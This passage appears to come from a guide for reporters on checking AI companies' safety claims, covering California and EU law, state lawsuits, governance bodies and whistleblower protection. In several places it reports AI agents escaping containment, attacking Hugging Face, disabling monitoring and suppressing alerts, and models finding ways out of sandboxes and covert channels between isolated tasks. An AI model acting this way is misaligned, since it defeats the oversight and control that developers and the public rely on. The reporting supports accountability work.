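| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |

The European fine is 600 times California's in this example, but the Act has no general ban on misleading the public about safety. Someone who spots a false safety claim in a blog post would have to rely on European consumer law instead.

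Details in articles about draft laws can become outdated. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* accurately described a version of SB 53 in which a catastrophe had to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. Lawmakers later lowered that number to 50, so anyone who quotes the article's figure today will misstate the law.

State laws could also lose their force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, recounts that Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, and that 36 attorneys general opposed a later attempt to put one in a defence bill. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge or discourage state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state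 law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one.

Under that order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, proposed a policy statement in July 2026. The statement addresses companies that alter a model's output because of state requirements, according to Inside Privacy (2026). SB 53 mostly regulates what companies disclose, not what their models write, so the proposal threatens it less than it threatens some other state laws. California has continued its oversight. In September, the California Attorney General's Office said the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with its laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

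### Liability without an AI law

So far, the biggest cases about AI safety claims rest on laws that long predate chatbots. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the federal test for deception, under which a statement or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must be material, meaning that it could affect what the consumer does. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

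Vague praise is usually legally safe for a company, because courts assume that reasonable people do not rely on it. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land reports that the complaint quoted a vague statement from OpenAI's website, that safety is "core to our mission", and a specific one from a LinkedIn advertisement, which promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". A court would find it hard to call the first statement false, but it could examine whether the protections were always on. Brinsa makes the same distinction for words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored", which may mean little in an essay but become factual claims in a sales document.

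On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts, so one state may win while another loses. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

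The states therefore have to prove that OpenAI misled the public. They don't have to prove that it broke an AI law, or even that its testing failed some technical standard. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, traces the approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, which had told the public that its platforms were safe for children. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

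OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before then. Newer protections would not make an earlier statement true, but they may affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now. Platformer expects the company to also argue that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. Those arguments apply better to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to those about what OpenAI said about its testing.

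Texas sued OpenAI on October 23. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). At that rate, 100 violations could bring a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and consumer cases can involve thousands of violations. Smalley also reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was in a close race for the Senate. Elected prosecutors gain from suing unpopular companies, so a lawsuit is weak evidence that a company lied until the prosecutor produces documents or a court rules.

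### California's suit and the federal inquiry

California's case, filed on November 16, most directly concerns the safety claims that AI companies make about their most powerful models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The company has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

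The cover of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for only a modest fine, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Under the older laws, he also doesn't need to show a risk of 50 casualties. Unfair-competition penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted 100,000 misled customers as one violation each, the maximum would be $250 million.

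OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. That may persuade a judge that OpenAI has improved, but it does not show whether its earlier assurances were true. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Their correspondence could settle that disagreement if it becomes public.

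On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi's source said the agency wants records of incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law, and the FTC has not accused either of doing so in this inquiry.

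The FTC has treated an AI safety claim as deceptive in at least one case. In 2024 it took action against NGL Labs, which made an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, partly because the company had said that its AI filtered out bullying. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and each later breach of the order can cost the company more than $50,000.

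### What companies tell investors

Securities law protects people who buy shares, and regulators have already used it against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating how a business uses AI. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI better at choosing investments. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand. Both cases were about what a product could do. A case about safety would use the same rules, but the regulator would have to show that the danger mattered to investors.

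A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for buyers. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue to recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated carefully, so they have a financial reason to check each sentence before publication that they don't have for a company blog post.

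This may be why Anthropic was franker about its AI research threshold in its November share filing ("may imminently meet") than in its August risk report. But prospectuses can also exaggerate danger, because lawyers protect the company by listing every risk they can think of. A general statement that AI "could cause catastrophic harm" is therefore weak evidence of what the company's executives believe. A specific admission about a named threshold is stronger evidence.

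Saying that a problem "may" occur can also create legal risk if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because it had warned that security failures could happen when it had already found one. Cotra judged that Anthropic had met its threshold by October. Anthropic might have disagreed in good faith, but a reporter should ask whether "may" in its filing referred to something that could happen later or something that might already have happened.

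### One sentence in three documents

Suppose an AI company writes, "We monitor all internal use of our most capable models," but its monitoring system misses 4% of sessions, and the safety team had told management so three months earlier. The table shows how American law might treat the sentence in three places.

| | Blog post | Framework under SB 53 | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The FTC or a state attorney general; California's under SB 53 too | California's attorney general | The SEC, or people who bought the shares |
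| What they would have to show | That it could mislead customers about something they cared about, or misstated how the company manages catastrophic risk | That the company did not do what it had promised | That it was false and important to investors |
| The company's best defence | Customers don't choose a chatbot for its internal monitoring | The framework allows exceptions elsewhere | A 4% gap would not have changed an investor's mind |
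| What it could lose | Court orders and penalties, which vary by state | Up to $1 million per violation | The buyers' losses on the shares |

Management's knowledge matters most for the blog post. If nobody at the company had known about the gap, and the company had checked its system sensibly, SB 53's good-faith exemption would probably protect the post. The exemption would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, and people who bought the company's shares could still sue it.

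The company's lawyers would probably keep the sentence out of a prospectus. They might instead write, "Our monitoring has not covered all internal use of our models and may fail to detect harmful behaviour." A reporter who found that version in a filing while "all" was still on the website would naturally ask the company which is correct.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of rules like SB 53's worry that companies will respond by saying less. An executive who tells an interviewer that the next model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster gives prosecutors a statement to quote, so executives may give fewer frank warnings and talk instead about benefits such as curing cancer. Companies may also cut their system cards to the legal minimum.

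California's suit gives this worry some support. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been better off keeping quiet.

Part of the reply is that a large developer can no longer stay fully silent. It must publish its framework and summarise its risk assessments, and it can't avoid liability by leaving out a fact that makes the rest misleading. The good-faith exemption also protects the executive in the interview, as long as the 10% is an honest and reasonable estimate. The statements most at risk are confident assurances that the company has not checked, and the public can do without those.

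These arguments are stronger for required documents than for voluntary ones. No law makes a company publish an awkward result from an optional experiment or let its researchers speak freely in public, and a cautious lawyer will advise against both even when a court would probably side with the company. Nobody seems to have measured how much legal risk reduces voluntary disclosure. It does not always prevent it. OpenAI reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though California was already investigating the company. A reader can compare a company's last system card before January 2026 with its latest one to see which kinds of unflattering results have disappeared.

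## Finding out who can stop a release

Most of these laws punish a company after it has released a model or misled the public. Governments occasionally act faster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. But usually only people inside the company can stop a model before anyone uses it. Companies therefore point to a board, a trust or a committee as proof that somebody can put safety before sales. To check this, an outsider needs to know what that body could do if the chief executive disagreed with it.

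### Five questions and where to look

1. Who appoints the body's members, and who can remove them?
2. What can it veto?
3. What does the company tell it, and how early?
4. Who can override it?
5. Has it ever used its power?

The verbs a company uses to describe a committee's role usually answer the second question. A committee that must "approve" a release can stop it, but one that "advises" or "reviews" may not be able to. The third question matters because a committee that first hears about a model the night before its launch will rarely veto it.

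| Document | Where to find it | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The state where the company is registered, often for a small fee | Who elects the directors, and what vote could change that |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general's website | What the company promised in return for approval |
| Safety framework | The company's website | Who decides on a release, and who can overrule whom |
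| Prospectus, annual report or proxy statement | The SEC's free online database | Who holds the votes, and who sits on which committee |
| A nonprofit's tax return | Public databases of US charities | Who runs the nonprofit, and what it pays them |

A power written into a company's certificate of incorporation is harder to remove than one written into its safety framework, because amending the certificate takes a shareholder vote and a public filing.

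These documents probably won't answer the fifth question, and the lack of an answer is hard to interpret. A committee that has never blocked a release may have no real power, or executives may hold back releases they expect it to reject. A reporter can ask about smaller signs of influence, such as how often the committee met about a particular model, whether it asked for more tests, and whether the launch date changed afterwards.

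### OpenAI's committee and its advisory group

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). But Mondaq's legal summary explains that only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, may appoint and remove the company's directors. An article that lists only the shareholders would therefore leave out the body that formally controls the company.

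Two groups deal with safety. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its one-page appendix on decision-making is the most useful part for finding out who can stop a release.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
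|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | The foundation's board |
| What can it veto? | Nothing | A product release |
| What does it see? | Reports on each model's abilities and safeguards | "Visibility into processes", plus any reports it requests |
| Who can override it? | The chief executive or a delegate | Nobody in the company's management |
| Has it used its power? | It has none to use | Its chair would not say in 2025 |

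The framework lets leadership act without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. This would limit leadership less than it seems to, because leadership would still choose the group's members every year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that California can enforce, refers to the same appendix, so a chief executive who overruled the group would probably be following the framework.

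On paper, the committee can stop the release of a new product, according to a statement from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were added. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

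OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee more protection. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors who delay a profitable model for safety reasons could cite this rule in their defence. But shareholders have little reason to enforce the rule, so enforcement depends mostly on the attorneys general.

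The committee's independence also depends on who sits on each board. At the time of the restructuring, nearly everyone on the foundation's board was also a director of the company, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy that gave OpenAI one year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. Two independent directors can still be outvoted, though one of them leads the committee. The deadline passed on October 28, 2026, and anyone can compare the two lists of directors to see whether OpenAI met it.

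A committee also needs well-informed staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reporter could ask who now writes the reports for the advisory group and the committee, and whether those people still have the same manager.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

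Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let the trustees elect and remove part of the board, and Anthropic designed this part to grow into a majority. The trustees own no stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. They have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. No public record shows them removing a director or opposing a release.

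The trust cannot directly veto a model's release. If the trustees objected to one, they could use their say over outside reviews of the risk reports, or press the directors and eventually replace some of them, but the model could be released before this had any effect. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's share offering makes this last provision more important, since new shareholders may have different priorities from existing ones. A prospectus has to describe the voting rights attached to a company's shares, so readers can check Anthropic's prospectus to see how many directors the trust elects after the offering and how large a majority could remove that right.

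Google DeepMind has no separate board of this kind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never disclosed its members. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google merged the lab with its other main AI group in 2023. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, but its founders hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a change.

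Google's safety framework mentions internal councils that review dangerous abilities. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. A reporter could ask Google to name a body with that power.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but the company dropped that status in 2024. It merged with Musk's social network, X, in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. The institute's reviewers, using evidence up to June 2026, found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, and its filings are a good source on who holds the votes. Because they also cover the rocket business, they may include only a few lines on AI safety committees, if the company has any.

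| Company | Body with the best claim to independence | Could it stop a release the chief executive wants? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Yes, on paper |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, through the board |
| Google DeepMind | None clearly identified | Google has not made this clear |
| xAI | None clearly identified | Probably not |

### The firing of Sam Altman

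On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right and did not need permission from Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many supported Altman, and many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman got his job back five days after the firing, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

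No document listed the staff or Microsoft among those who could override the board, but together they could, because the board would control very little if the staff left. An outsider answering the fourth question should therefore include anyone who could take away the staff, the money or the computing power.

The episode is an imperfect test of safety governance. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of OpenAI's work. The old board also explained itself very badly, and more employees might have taken its side if it had published its evidence. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote in The Economist that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

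The board's formal power did win some concessions. Altman returned without his board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024, and he accepted an investigation. Delaying one model by a month would also give employees and investors much less reason to revolt than firing a chief executive, so the committee's present power may be easier to use than the one the board used in 2023.

### The pause of September 2026

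The second test began on September 20, 2026, when a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI wrote that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That stated assumption had proved false, which was a good reason to stop.

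| Date in 2026 | Event | Who outside OpenAI could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 | The model reaches the chatbot, and OpenAI stops that training run | Perhaps the chatbot's operator |
| September 25–26 | OpenAI discloses incidents involving federal websites and announces a wider pause | The federal agencies, for the incidents only |
| October 1 | Training resumes, by OpenAI's account | Nobody, without access to its systems |
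| October 23 | OpenAI describes its new containment and discloses a flaw in widely used software | The software's makers, for the flaw only |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces that four outside groups are starting work inside the company | The four groups |

It is unclear how long the pause lasted. OpenAI counts it from September 20, but its incident report describes stopping one run and "subsequently" deciding to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt development hours after the disclosures on September 25. If the wider pause started then, it lasted less than a week instead of eleven days. The timing also makes it harder to tell how much the escape motivated the pause and how much the bad publicity did.

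OpenAI has not made clear who ordered the pause. The passage IANS quotes says only that "we" decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could have decided alone or followed the advisory group's recommendation, or the board's safety committee could have imposed the pause. The pause would show that somebody can stop work against the chief executive's wishes only if the committee imposed it over his objection. Altman had been calling for a slowdown, so he may well have agreed. OpenAI could say whether the committee voted, and on what day, without revealing any technical secret.

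The people closest to the model also had the power to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says the teams on call are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. Under that rule, the run on September 20 should have stopped within about 45 minutes, counting the 15 minutes before the alert, but it took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI may not have classed the alert as one of the most serious, in which case a reporter should ask why.

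Outsiders could verify very little about the pause. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own defences again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 24, more than three weeks after the date OpenAI gives for it.

OpenAI did change its practices: it took training offline, abandoned the run that had escaped, and started a new one. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its own models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

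The most useful change for outsiders came in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The announcement also covers how to settle disputes and when the groups may publish. They arrived too late to observe the pause, but OpenAI could let one of them inspect the records and confirm the dates. None of these changes gives anyone new power to stop a release.

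### Commercial pressure and formal power

The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Weissman, a critic of the 2025 restructuring, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The closest example was the firing of Altman, which the business reversed in five days. In a post summarised by *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

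Pressure can also affect how a company applies its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and some training of Astra was continuing under stricter security.

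OpenAI can argue that those stricter requirements were the safeguards its rule called for. It had also paused a lot of other work and its largest planned training run, at what it called "great cost". So the rule may well have influenced what OpenAI did. But the company's leadership decided what counted as compliance, and no outside body had to agree.

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that formal powers matter. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared the result with OpenAI's plan of December 2024, under which a separate nonprofit would have done charitable work with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the charity and could have gone to court. OpenAI ended up with a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and a committee that can stop a release, neither of which was in its original plan.

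Unlike the board in 2023, the attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs and could not lose its staff to a rival. The Safety and Security Committee falls somewhere between the two. Its members don't work for Altman, but they depend on his company for information and would face the consequences of a costly delay.

The pauses of 2026 therefore show only that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop some work for days or weeks after an embarrassing failure that engineers could repair. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. A harder test would be a chief executive who wanted to release a finished, profitable model despite a danger that nobody knew how to fix. The public record contains no clear case in which a safety body at any of these four companies stopped a release in that situation.

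## Checking whether staff can speak

Staff can contradict claims that nobody else can test. If a safety body at one of these companies tried to stop a release and failed, outsiders would probably hear about it from an employee. The public learned how much less computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received than it was promised mainly because people familiar with the team talked to Fortune. An engineer may also know of sessions that a company's internal monitoring missed.

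Employees may stay quiet if they could lose their jobs or shares for speaking up. Before treating a lack of complaints as reassuring, an outsider should find out whether staff could complain safely.

### What a working channel needs

A whistleblower channel is a protected way for staff to report danger or broken promises to someone inside the company or to an outside authority. A good one has five parts.

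- It covers safety concerns as well as crimes. Releasing a model that failed an internal test may break no law.
- It includes a route around management, such as a board member or an outside hotline, because the complaint may be about the chief executive.
- It protects people from retaliation, including quieter kinds such as a bad review or exclusion from meetings.
- No contract overrides it. A confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets and still make an exception for safety reports. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, can forbid even true statements that reveal no secrets.
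- The company publishes figures on its use, such as how many reports it received, how many it upheld and how many people complained of retaliation afterwards.

If a company with 3,000 staff gets no reports through its reporting channel in a year, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines, found a median of about 1.6 reports per 100 employees among its clients in 2023, most of them about ordinary workplace problems. At that rate, the company would get nearly 50 reports a year.

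### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's wealth.

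Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Praise or silence from someone who left OpenAI before then is therefore poor evidence of what that person thought.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks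 after other routes had failed. This last request was the hardest for companies to accept, though the signatories said staff should first use an adequate internal route if one existed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a familiar pattern in which a company loses interest in a safety or ethics team, some team members protest in public, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's job. The pattern comes from a few well-known cases, so readers can't use it to predict what a particular company will do.

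### What companies publish now

By June 2026, only two of the nine companies assessed by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy that outsiders could read in full. Google describes its reporting channels in a code of conduct. Meta's code refers to a policy that only its staff and some others can see. The institute scored the companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, based mainly on international standards for whistleblowing. The table shows some of the scores for the four highest-scoring companies.

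| Does the policy… | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protect reports that the company broke its safety framework? | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| protect reports that it misled evaluators, regulators or the public? | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| offer a separate route for complaints about senior executives? | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| say that secrecy agreements can't block safety reports? | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
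| provide for a year of checks for retaliation after a case closes? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| provide for regular figures on how well the channel works? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for all five areas of the assessment | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The other five companies averaged 1.0 or less. A zero means only that the institute found no evidence. Google's high score may be overstated, because it depends heavily on answers Google gave the institute about a policy the public can't read.

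Five companies returned the institute's 2026 survey, which had 16 questions on whistleblowing. Google and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped those questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year. OpenAI answered them in detail.

One question was which of five kinds of concern the company's policy explicitly covered. OpenAI ticked four, including violations of its safety framework and pressure to compromise safety. It did not tick misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, the kind most relevant to checking safety claims. An employee who reported such a statement might still be protected, because the policy covers violations of law and some misleading statements are illegal.

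Another question was whether the policy protected staff who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or campaign groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest answer, but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. A newspaper is not such an agency, so an employee who read only "Full" could call a reporter, wrongly believing that the policy protected them.

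OpenAI acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. It said it now uses non-disparagement agreements only when they bind both sides. Its list of people protected against retaliation did not include former employees.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Meta got full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, but it has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book is about Facebook, not the dangers of AI, but Meta's AI researchers can still see what happened to her. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

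### What the law protects

California's SB 53 requires some of this protection. An AI developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions, according to the institute's summary.

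SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects reports only if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so it doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

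An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company usually holds the records of why it fired someone.

The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further and can protect someone who talks to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it offers little protection to staff in San Francisco.

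No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI security flaws and dangers, and would stop companies from removing that protection by contract. Congress does not appear to have passed it. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) described federal lawmakers in September as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage on AI. Solender's list of ideas included a compulsory kill switch, a pause and a new select committee, but not whistleblower protection.

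### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

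A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers | What could settle it |
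|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of breaking its rules on information | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | The investigation's findings and the text of the rules |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Has not linked the dismissals to it | Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR | The messages, which METR should also have |
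| Wang's access to an executive's email | No details | Wang had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests and access logs |
| Balesni's work with other companies | No details | Senior leaders knew about it, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents | Balesni's messages to managers and directors |

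The second column has little detail because OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third has more, but it comes from people with reputations to defend. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, what their jobs were, or that Wang opened the message. The researchers also deny leaking information to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that Astra might be hard to monitor. They say the article undermined their work.

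Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break an information rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so it matters when OpenAI wrote the rules they allegedly broke and whether it told them about those rules.

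Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material. The resemblance to Balesni's account could mean that OpenAI uses secrecy rules against critics, or that safety researchers break such rules more often because they share drafts with outsiders more than most staff do.

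SB 53 might not help the three dismissed employees. They probably count as covered employees, but talking to METR is not a protected report. They would have a stronger case if they had warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. A lawsuit would at least help outsiders, since both sides would have to hand over documents.

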